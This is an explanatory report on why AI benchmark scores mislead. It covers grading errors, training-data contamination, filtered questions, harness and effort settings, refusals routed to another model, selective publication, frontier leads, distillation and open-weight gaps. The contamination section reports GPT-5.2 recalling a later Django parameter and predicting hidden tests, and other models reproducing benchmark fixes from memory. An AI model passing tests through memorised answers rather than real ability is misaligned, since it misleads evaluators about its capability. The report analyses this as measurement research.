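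Corrections can also widen a gap. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded the exam's physics questions. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been almost level, at 47.0% and 47.3%. After the corrections, they scored 75.7% and 78.7%. These percentages are consistent with 116 questions remaining, in which case the new gap would be three or four questions, too few to show which model is better.

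The same experts examined 152 apparent failures on three other physics benchmarks and attributed only four to the models. On two of these benchmarks, the main cause was the grader, a program that compares answers by fixed rules and can reject a correct one.

The exam's organisers have since refined it into HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), an outside evaluator, replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in its index of model capability. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and GPT-6 Astra 64%. Both scored 78% on reasoning, so the whole gap comes from the knowledge half, where they scored 58% and 50%. With a different mix of the two kinds of question, the gap could be anywhere from 0 to 8 points.

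On GPQA Diamond, faulty questions matter mostly for the highest scores. Lab Index, a website about AI benchmarks, cites an Epoch AI analysis that puts the highest attainable score at about 95%, because 5–10% of the questions may be invalid. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 96.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. The two figures are compatible, because a model that answers every valid question correctly and guesses on the others would get a quarter of the invalid ones right. It would score 96.3% if about 5% of the questions, or ten, were invalid.

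The best models have similar scores. In the last results from Vals AI, 17 models scored between 92.4% and 95.5%, a difference of six questions.

### Answers in the training data

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them can be passed only by adding a parameter named edit_only to Django, which the task description does not explicitly require. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of Django had such a parameter and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score on the benchmark had risen in the preceding six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%).

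OpenAI then looked for memorised material in its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the human fix and the tests, and had it question the target model over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail the target model revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

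All three models reproduced parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of one task's description and output the right method name and the exact condition that the fix had added. Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's identifier.

This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training, but it does not show how much this affected their scores. OpenAI reports that models did better on tasks they had seen, but does not say how much better or how many tasks each model had memorised. The questioning was also far more insistent than a normal test, which does not ask for the original fix. Memory adds nothing to the score on a task that the model would have solved anyway.

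If all developers train on the same public code, contamination may raise all their scores and barely change the gaps between them. It biases a comparison if one model was trained on more of the tasks or memorised them better. Newer models probably have an advantage, because copies and discussions of a public benchmark accumulate online. Anthropic ran its own checks for memorised solutions on Mythos Preview. When OpenAI probed models on SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

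Many evaluators now keep questions or answers private. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, five of the nine benchmarks in its index are private, and they make up 60% of the total weight. When Artificial Analysis introduced this version of the index, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, though the tasks had also changed. Phan and colleagues also held back a private set of questions for Humanity's Last Exam. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably memorised some of the answers.

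One developer may have access to a test that is otherwise private. Epoch AI's FrontierMath has 338 mathematics problems, of which only 12 are public. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and has all their questions and solutions, except the solutions to a holdout set of 50. This does not show that OpenAI trained on them, but its rivals have no such access, so the arrangement could bias comparisons between developers. The holdout set offers a way to check for this bias.

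Keeping a benchmark's problems private also makes it harder for outsiders to find errors. The errors in FrontierMath's first version remained until June 2026, when Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed another 12 (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*).

### Questions chosen because models failed them

Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that leading models had got wrong. This lowered the first scores and also biases comparisons between the models used to filter the questions and later models.

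Suppose two equally good models can each answer 30% of the candidate questions, but not the same 30%. If the organisers use the first model as the filter, they throw out every question it got right, so it scores about 0% on those that remain. If the second model's successes are unrelated to the first's, it still scores 30%. Real models tend to succeed on many of the same questions, so the gap is smaller, but it still favours the model that wasn't used as the filter. The jump from GPT-4o's 2.7% to a later model's score therefore overstates progress. A comparison between two later models is much more reliable.

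Removing the questions that models answer correctly also concentrates errors. Imagine 1,000 candidate questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers. If the models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, only 190 of those remain. Almost all of the 50 faulty questions remain too, because a model that gives the correct answer to one is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%. Human review should catch some of them, but Phan and colleagues did not require reviewers to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

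Artificial Analysis used a different filter for CritPt v2, a benchmark of 70 research-level physics questions. It removed the 30 questions that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. On the 40 that remain, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both models can solve the 30 removed questions, their scores on the full set would be 84% and 78%. The filter would then have widened the gap from 6 points to 11, but it could not have changed the ranking, because both models would lose the same 30 correct answers.

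### Harness, effort and length limits

On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes both figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

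In the standard setup, Fable 5.2 is about 9 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. It appears to be 21 points behind if its 79% in that setup is compared with the 100% GPT-6.2 Astra scored in an adapted one. The 100% is good evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do with suitable software, but comparing the two models at their best would require an adapted setup for Fable 5.2 as well.

Differences in reasoning effort can also widen the gap between two models' scores. Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5.1 by 28 points on GPQA Diamond in the Inspect Evals run of December 2025, in which GPT-5.1 probably used little reasoning effort. In the Vals AI results for the same 198 questions, Gemini 3 Pro's lead is only 5 points, 91.7% to 86.6%.

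Even identical settings can favour one model. *The Metanym Game* (2026) tested 12 models on the GPQA Diamond questions and limited every reply to 2,048 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82 questions right and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash got 121, but many replies hit the limit before reaching an answer. The grader found no readable answer in 103 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies and 50 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Of the readable answers, 86% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's were right, compared with 82% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The researchers then raised the limit to 8,192 tokens and repeated the questions that had no readable answer.

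The comparison also depends on whether the models get equal effort settings or equal budgets. At maximum effort, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 on Artificial Analysis' index and costs $10.04 per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 and costs $1.27. At low effort, Opus 5.5 scores 35 and costs $0.98 per task. On a budget of about a dollar per task, GPT-6.1 Sol is 20 points ahead.

Outside evaluators reduce these problems by testing models in a common harness. Artificial Analysis runs several of its tests in its own harness, Stirrup, and repeats five of the nine tests three or five times. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI allows every model up to a million tokens. The harness makes the model submit an answer at 660,000 tokens, so a model that thinks for a long time is less likely to finish without one. A common harness can still suit some models better than others, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest.

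### Refused questions

Claude Fable 5 was hard to test because of its safeguards. Anthropic's software screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and kept flagged prompts from reaching the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that in Anthropic's own apps the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered these prompts instead, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Evaluators who used the programming interface got a refusal, and could either count it as a failure or have Opus 4.8 answer the question.

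Vals AI published two GPQA Diamond scores for Fable 5. The model scored 93.2% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. It scored 55.6% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. The difference is about 75 questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly.

Neither figure measures Fable 5's knowledge of science well. Opus 4.8 scored 92.4% by itself. The first version puts Fable 5 within a point of that, partly because Opus 4.8 supplied many of Fable 5's answers. The second puts Fable 5 37 points behind Opus 4.8, the weaker model. The choice of version hardly mattered on the wider Vals Index, which covers mostly economically useful tasks, where the scores were 75.1% and 74.9%.

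Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, also compares models on only the tasks that Fable 5 completed without Opus 4.8 taking over. Of those, Fable 5 passed 22.8%, GPT-5.5 23.8% and Opus 4.8 15.8%. When the tasks that Opus 4.8 took over are included, Fable 5 scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%. The first comparison is the better guide to capability, because all three models face the same tasks and no other model helps Fable 5. But it leaves out many science tasks, where the gap may be different.

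The right version depends on the question. A biologist choosing a model needs to know how often it will refuse, while someone measuring the pace of progress needs to know what the model could have answered. Both should know how many answers came from another model. For example, Artificial Analysis reported that Opus 4.8 had handled about 8% of the tasks in its index.

ARC Prize published no score because it declined to run its verified tests under Anthropic's data retention terms. Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, so it would have had a copy of the private questions.

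### Which results get published

A developer can exaggerate a gap without misreporting any score by choosing which tests to publish. In Artificial Analysis' October 2026 results, six models each lead at least one of the nine tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for example, is 8 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the overall index but leads on AutomationBench-AA, a test of automating work in business software. If Google reported only that test, Gemini 4 Argon would appear to be the best model.

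A developer that chooses which test results to feature can show a lead that is due only to chance. Suppose two equally good models take 20 tests, and the difference between their scores on each test has a standard error of 2.6 points, as on GPQA Diamond. Each model's largest lead over the other will average about 5 points. An announcement that features only that test presents noise as a gap, and the bias always favours the developer that chose the test.

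The source of the rival's score also matters. Anthropic's April 2026 comparison used Google's own GPQA Diamond score for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was 3.0 points above Claude Opus 4.6's. Vals AI ran both models itself and found a gap of 5.8 points. Its scores differ from the published ones by only two or three questions per model, but in opposite directions, which widens the gap. This does not mean that either developer misreported anything.

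Outside indexes avoid this kind of selection by giving every model the same set of tests, with weights that developers do not control. Their makers still have to choose those weights, and close rankings can depend on the choice. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57 on Artificial Analysis' index, partly because HLE-Diamond, where it is 4 points ahead, counts for 10%. If that weight went to Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks, where GPT-6 Astra is 4 points ahead, the overall lead would shrink by 0.8 points and almost disappear.

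## Why did GPT-4 lead for almost a year and later models for weeks?

GPT-4 was the highest-scoring public model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days after OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 later leaders up to June 2026, which held first place for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 led for longer because it scored unusually far above earlier models and its rivals were late to respond. Developers also now release models much more often, which shortens every lead even if rivals catch up no faster.

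### How far GPT-4 jumped

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and with the best results other developers had published. The tests include MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and HumanEval, a set of 164 exercises in writing short Python functions. OpenAI also used the Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing exam for new lawyers in most US states, and problems from the programming websites LeetCode and Codeforces.

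| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Best rival language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.4% | 70.0% | 70.7% (Google's U-PaLM) |
| HumanEval | 67.0% | 48.1% | 26.2% (Google's PaLM) |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 of 400 | 213 of 400 | – |
| LeetCode | 55 of 166 | 20 of 166 | – |
| Codeforces rating | 392 | 260 | – |

On MMLU, GPT-4 made 54% fewer errors than Google's U-PaLM. Three years later, Claude Mythos Preview made fewer errors than Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro by about the same percentage. GPT-4 led U-PaLM by 16 points on MMLU, but it led Flan-PaLM, a version of Google's PaLM with extra training in following instructions, by 11 points. Flan-PaLM scored 75.2%.

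The 41-point lead over PaLM on HumanEval is more misleading. Researchers had already reached 65.8% with a GPT-3.5 model and a harness called CodeT, which generates many programs and many tests, then picks a program that the tests support. GPT-4 solved two more problems than this setup did, though with a single attempt at each. On the harder Codeforces contests, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both ranked in the bottom 5% of human competitors.

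OpenAI placed GPT-4's bar exam score around the top 10% of test-takers, which was probably too generous. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises a reanalysis by Martinez, who compared GPT-4 with more representative groups. GPT-4 ranked at the 68th percentile of people who sat the exam in July and the 45th percentile of qualified lawyers. On the written parts, it reached only the 15th percentile of qualified lawyers. The reanalysis lowers GPT-4's rank among humans but does not change its 85-point gain over GPT-3.5.

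Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 125.8 on the ECI and Claude 2, which Anthropic released four months later, at 119.4. Before the first reasoning models, the best score was rising by about 6 points a year, so Claude 2 was roughly a year behind. This estimate is very uncertain, because GPT-4's interval runs from 121.4 to 133.4, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 scores only 121.7, about 2 points above Claude 2.

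### Compute, secrecy and a late start

GPT-4 had far more training compute than its 2023 rivals. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The table gives other models' compute as a multiple of GPT-4's.

| Model | Release | Compute relative to GPT-4 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B (Meta) | July 2023 | 0.04 | 113.2 |
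| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | July 2023 | 0.19 | 119.4 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 1 | 125.8 |
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral AI) | July 2024 | 1 | 127.5 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 1.8 | 129.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 0.16 | 133.0 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 18 | 137.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | 0.46 | 149.7 |

The first five rows fit the idea that compute gave GPT-4 its lead. Its 2023 rivals used a fifth of its compute or less and scored well below it, and two models with at least as much compute passed it in 2024. But the evidence is incomplete, because Epoch has no compute estimate for Claude 3 Opus, which ended the lead, and calls its estimate for Claude 2 speculative.

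The last three rows show that better methods can quickly overcome a compute advantage. DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4 by 7 points with about a sixth of the compute, because developers had learned to train more efficiently in the 21 months between the two models. GPT-4.5 used 18 times as much compute as GPT-4 but scored 5 points below o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier.

OpenAI also kept GPT-4's methods secret. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* leaves out the model's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. This must have slowed rivals somewhat, but it can't explain why GPT-4's lead was so much longer than later ones, because OpenAI didn't publish how it trained o1 either, and o1 led for 98 days.

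The late start of GPT-4's rivals better explains the difference. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, more than three months before ChatGPT made language models a commercial priority across the industry. A company that began investing in response to ChatGPT was already behind GPT-4, which was not yet public, and still had to obtain chips and train its own model. Mistral AI and xAI, which now develop large models, had not been founded when OpenAI finished training GPT-4. By the time o1 appeared, several well-funded developers were already working at full speed. The evidence for this explanation is mostly dates, and the explanation overlaps with the first one, since a company that starts late also has less compute.

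OpenAI itself did little to end GPT-4's lead. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that OpenAI built its next two versions, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, to be cheaper and faster rather than more capable. If OpenAI had released a model with a clearly higher score in late 2023, GPT-4 would have lost the top position, though OpenAI would have kept it.

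### The leads since GPT-4

Epoch AI measures a lead as the number of days between the release of one record-setting model and the release of the next. The table lists the six longest leads, and its last column is derived from the release dates and scores in the same data.

| Model | Developer | Reached the top | Days at the top | Overtaken by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | Claude 3 Opus |
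| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 98 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 96 | o1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | o1-mini |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 61 | GPT-5 Pro |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 58 | GPT-5 |

In three of the six cases, one OpenAI model overtook another. A developer can therefore lead for much longer than any one of its models does. OpenAI led for 194 days from the release of o1-mini until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. It led again for at least 161 days in 2025, from o3-pro until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. Both runs lasted months rather than weeks, though they were far shorter than GPT-4's 352 days.

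Epoch counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. GPT-5 Pro ended GPT-5's lead by scoring 150.5 to GPT-5's 150.0, a difference well within the margin of error. Without that change, GPT-5 would have led for 103 days, until Gemini 3 Pro appeared, and would rank second in the table. Epoch expects that several leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted.

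GPT-4's lead is uncertain for the same reason. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.9, just 1 point more than GPT-4, so it may not have been better, and GPT-4's lead may have lasted beyond February 2024. But Epoch has no ECI score for the first version of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. If that version was better than GPT-4, GPT-4 led for only 237 days, although OpenAI's lead as a company would be unchanged.

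Close leads can also reverse when Epoch refits the index. In the data behind the table, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, so GPT-5.5 Pro still leads after Fable 5's release in June 2026. In Epoch's September data, Fable 5 is 0.8 points ahead, so GPT-5.5 Pro's lead would have lasted 47 days. The table also leaves out held-back models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Epoch has not scored.

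More frequent releases shorten leads even when progress is no faster and rivals are no better at catching up. Suppose the best score rises by 14 points in a year. If the rise comes in two steps of 7 points, each record stands for six months, but if it comes in seven steps of 2 points, each record stands for 52 days.

More frequent releases have probably had a large effect on how long a model leads. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and calculate the average time between frontier releases in each. It fell from 213 days in the first era, which ended in 2024, to 120 days in the era of reasoning models and 51 days in the era of agents, which they date from late 2025. The last figure, which covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, is close to the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays ahead.

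The turnover continued through the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the record, at 169, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November with a score of 174. On 17 November, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Fable 5.2 had raised the record by 5 points, about four months of progress at the recent trend of 14 points a year, but its clear lead over OpenAI's best model lasted about a week.

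### How rivals close a lead

GPT-4 led for almost a year because no competitor with a similar budget and similar ideas was close behind it. When two companies are that evenly matched, each usually has its next model well under way when the other releases one, so the lead depends mostly on whose release came last. OpenAI, for example, must have been developing GPT-6.2 Astra long before it saw Claude Fable 5.2, because nobody can copy a frontier model in a week.

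A developer without a comparable model has to learn what the leader did. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company moves ahead with an advance, and the others identify it, reverse-engineer it and build it into their own models. Some clues are public before the model is released. Before o1, OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding a model for each correct step of a solution, and had hired Noam Brown, a researcher known for game-playing AI that plans ahead. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, but by the middle of that year all the major developers were already publishing research on letting models compute for longer before they answer.

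Rivals can learn for free from the benchmark scores in an announcement that a method works, even without the details. They can then invest in the same direction with much less risk of ending up with nothing.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change employers. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which built the model that ended GPT-4's lead, and former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral AI. It is hard to measure how much such moves shorten leads, because it is hard to separate what a researcher brought from what the new employer would have worked out anyway.

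Distillation is a more direct route. It means training one model on another's outputs so that it learns to give similar answers. The developer of the weaker model can collect these outputs by sending questions to the stronger one, without access to its parameters or training data. Distillation works well when both models belong to the same developer. For example, DeepSeek trained several smaller open-weight models on outputs from its reasoning model R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models outperformed their ordinary versions.

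Distillation is better suited to catching up than to taking the lead, because the stronger model's answers limit what the weaker one can learn from them. It also makes catching up cheaper than leading, since the follower does not have to pay for the failed experiments behind those answers. It is usually hard for outsiders to tell how much rivals have relied on distillation, because developers rarely publish their training data and the web is full of text from other companies' models.

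### DeepSeek-R1 and o1

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company outside the leading group, released R1 as an open-weight model on 20 January 2025. That was 130 days after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 34 days after the date from which Epoch counts o1's lead. R1 scores 139.7 on the ECI, above o1-preview's 135.9 and 3 points, or about 11 weeks of progress, below o1's 142.7. The intervals for R1 and o1 overlap, so that gap is uncertain.

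DeepSeek began with its own base model, DeepSeek-V3, and trained it by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. In the first experiment, Guo and colleagues gave the model no worked examples to imitate. It attempted each question 16 times, and each attempt was rewarded for a correct final answer and for keeping to a fixed format. The training then reinforced the attempts that scored above the average of the 16. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

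The result, R1-Zero, reasoned well but wrote badly and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, more reinforcement learning and training on ordinary conversation. These changes made the model much better at following instructions but had little effect on its mathematics. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, below R1-Zero's 75.8%.

DeepSeek matched the part of the advance that was easiest to train, on tasks where a program can check an answer in seconds. Software engineering tasks take a long time to run and grade, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on them, and it acknowledges that R1 was not much better at them than DeepSeek-V3.

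R1 was also cheap to train. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) puts the cost at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. Rival models are thought to have cost tens of millions. The low cost affects how long leads last, because many companies with a good base model can afford a step that costs a few hundred thousand dollars.

Researchers at OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. When Nature's reviewers raised this, DeepSeek denied it, saying that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. However, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers from OpenAI models, so the base model may have picked up some of their knowledge indirectly. They say they did not add such text on purpose.

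The denial is credible for two reasons. OpenAI did not show users o1's full chain of thought, which left little of its reasoning to copy. Other laboratories have also tried DeepSeek's training method. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that the laboratories' results suggest the method works well enough without OpenAI's examples. Tunstall could not completely rule out that DeepSeek had used some, and DeepSeek has not published the training data that would show whether it did.

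R1 then made it easier for everyone else to catch up. DeepSeek released both the model and a description of the method, so what one company had kept secret in September 2024 was public four months later. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* quotes Subbarao Kambhampati, another reviewer, as saying that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". Huan Sun of Ohio State University thought that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way.

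Cloutier and colleagues found a longer gap when they ran the models on their own selection of benchmarks for the reasoning era. In their tests, R1 was 12 points behind at first, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version of R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. The two measures may differ mainly in which OpenAI model DeepSeek had to match. On the ECI, the May version scores 142.0, close to o1's 142.7 and well above o1-preview's 135.9.

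### How far behind are open-weight models?

By several measures, open-weight models came closest to the frontier with R1. The gap has since grown, though how much depends on the tests and on what counts as catching up.

Epoch AI estimates that between 1 January and 28 May 2026 the best open-weight model was on average 8 ECI points (90% interval 7 to 11) and four months behind the best model overall. Its October 2025 estimate, for the period since January 2023, was about 7 points and three months. The increase is small, and some of it could come from refitting the index. For example, Epoch compared the earlier 7-point gap to the one between o3 and GPT-5, but in its 2026 data those two models are only 3 points apart.

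Epoch's average lag of four months depends on a generous definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better. It counts the open-weight model as level if that model wins in at least 5% of the fits to resampled scores, so a model that is probably weaker can count as having caught up. If Epoch required a higher score, the average lag would be six months.

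Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, shows how the stricter version works. It scores 151.6 in the data for that estimate. The frontier had passed that level on 18 November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. It trailed GPT-5.4 Pro by 6 points, and the gap grew to almost 8 three days later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro.

Epoch gives two reasons why even six months may be too low an estimate of the lag. Leading developers do not always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models are roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. These figures are based on how long open-weight models took to match each score after a closed model first reached it, with scores usually spaced 5 percentage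 points apart. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

The most likely reason for the difference is training aimed at the public tests. Developers of open-weight models may have filtered benchmark questions out of their training data less carefully than developers of closed models, or trained their models more on similar tasks. Part of the difference could also come from how evaluators run private tests. To keep the questions secret, they often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the developer's own. Developers can also have access to private tests, as OpenAI does to most of FrontierMath, and this could make closed models look further ahead than they are.

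Cloutier and colleagues see a more favourable trend for open-weight models. They conclude that the time these models take to match the first closed model of each era halves from one era to the next. It took eight and a half months in the reasoning era, and in the next era Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. But there are only three eras, each with its own tests, and the result depends on which closed model is the starting point. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the study's tests, and the first open-weight model to pass it, GLM-5.2, took six months, which is shorter than in the reasoning era but more than half as long.

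Their own experience also suggests that the scores overstate the abilities of open-weight models. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 could beat Claude Fable 5 on their combined score, yet they still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to how easily developers can train for public benchmarks.

In October 2026, after moving most of its index to private tests, Artificial Analysis found a 12-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released. The best two models that people could download scored 32, which was 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and below the 36 scored by Claude Haiku 5.5, a much weaker Anthropic model. The 12-point gap was up from 3 points on the previous version of the index. Because the tests had changed, this increase is better evidence that the older tests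 had understated the gap than that open-weight models fell behind that autumn.

The gap varies greatly by subject. On Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 34% and the best downloadable model 13%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work on the command line, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67%, the highest of any model.

A new US rule could slow the companies that develop these models, most of which are Chinese. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on Nvidia's H800 chips, which the United States barred from sale to China in 2023. Chinese companies have since rented chips in data centres abroad. The new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major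 releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to chips abroad entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026).

If each new Moonshot model still came as close to the frontier as before, and the frontier kept rising by 14 ECI points a year, the extra six months would leave Moonshot about 7 points further behind just before each release, and 3 to 4 points further behind on average. Less compute would probably also make the new models weaker. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 24 points more than GPT-4 with less than half the training compute, so better methods could make up for part of the loss.

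## Why did scores on science and reasoning tests jump after September 2024?

OpenAI introduced the reasoning model, the advance that DeepSeek later copied with R1, when it released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Before that, scores on hard science questions had risen slowly. When Rein and colleagues published GPQA in November 2023, their best GPT-4 setup answered 39% of the full question set correctly, against 25% for guessing. By the summer of 2024, GPT-4o scored 50.6% on the Diamond subset, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at 59.4%. Andrew White, a chemist at FutureHouse, told Nature that the lack of improvement on scientific tasks since GPT-4 had surprised and disappointed observers, and that o1 had changed this (Human Progress reprints the remarks).

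On GPQA Diamond, o1-preview scored 73.3%, 14 points above the previous record. The full o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, scored 77.3%. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the same questions, and they scored just under 70%.

### How a reasoning model learns

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. This teaches it to imitate worked solutions, but imitation is less reliable when a solution is long. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and never corrects itself, it completes a 20-step solution without an error only 54% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. A long chain of thought therefore helps only if the steps are very reliable or the model can correct its own mistakes.

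Reinforcement learning trains for both. OpenAI has not published its exact method, but R1 shows how such training can work. For each problem, DeepSeek changed the model's parameters to make the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of the others less likely.

DeepSeek's method weights each attempt by its advantage over the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

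Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model solves a problem in 4 of 16 attempts. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore requires problems that the model sometimes solves, and harder ones as it improves.

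Training reinforces a habit such as checking a result because attempts that include it reach the right answer more often, so nobody has to grade the individual steps. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the first isn't working. DeepSeek saw R1-Zero's answers grow longer during training, although the reward didn't take length into account.

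### More computation per question

A reasoning model can also use more computation after training, by writing more before it answers a question. OpenAI charted o1's accuracy on the AIME, a qualifying contest for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, against the computation used in training and the computation used in answering. Accuracy rose smoothly in both charts. Both use a logarithmic scale for computation, so each equal step along the scale multiplies the computation by the same factor. OpenAI did not publish the amounts, so the charts don't show how much computation a given gain required.

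Repeated attempts are another way to use more computation. In a majority vote, the model answers the same question many times and submits its most common answer. The table gives OpenAI's results with one attempt and with a majority vote over 64 attempts. The o3 figures are for the version OpenAI released in April 2025.

| Test | Attempts per question | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
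| GPQA Diamond | 1 | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | vote of 64 | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% | – |
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% | 91.6% |
| AIME 2024 | vote of 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% | – |

On average, GPT-4o solved between one and two of the AIME's 15 problems, and o1 solved 11. (OpenAI reports GPT-4o's score as 12% in its text and 9.3% in its table.) With 1,000 attempts and a learned scoring function to choose among them, o1 reached 93%, or about 14 problems. That would have placed it among the top 500 students in the United States.

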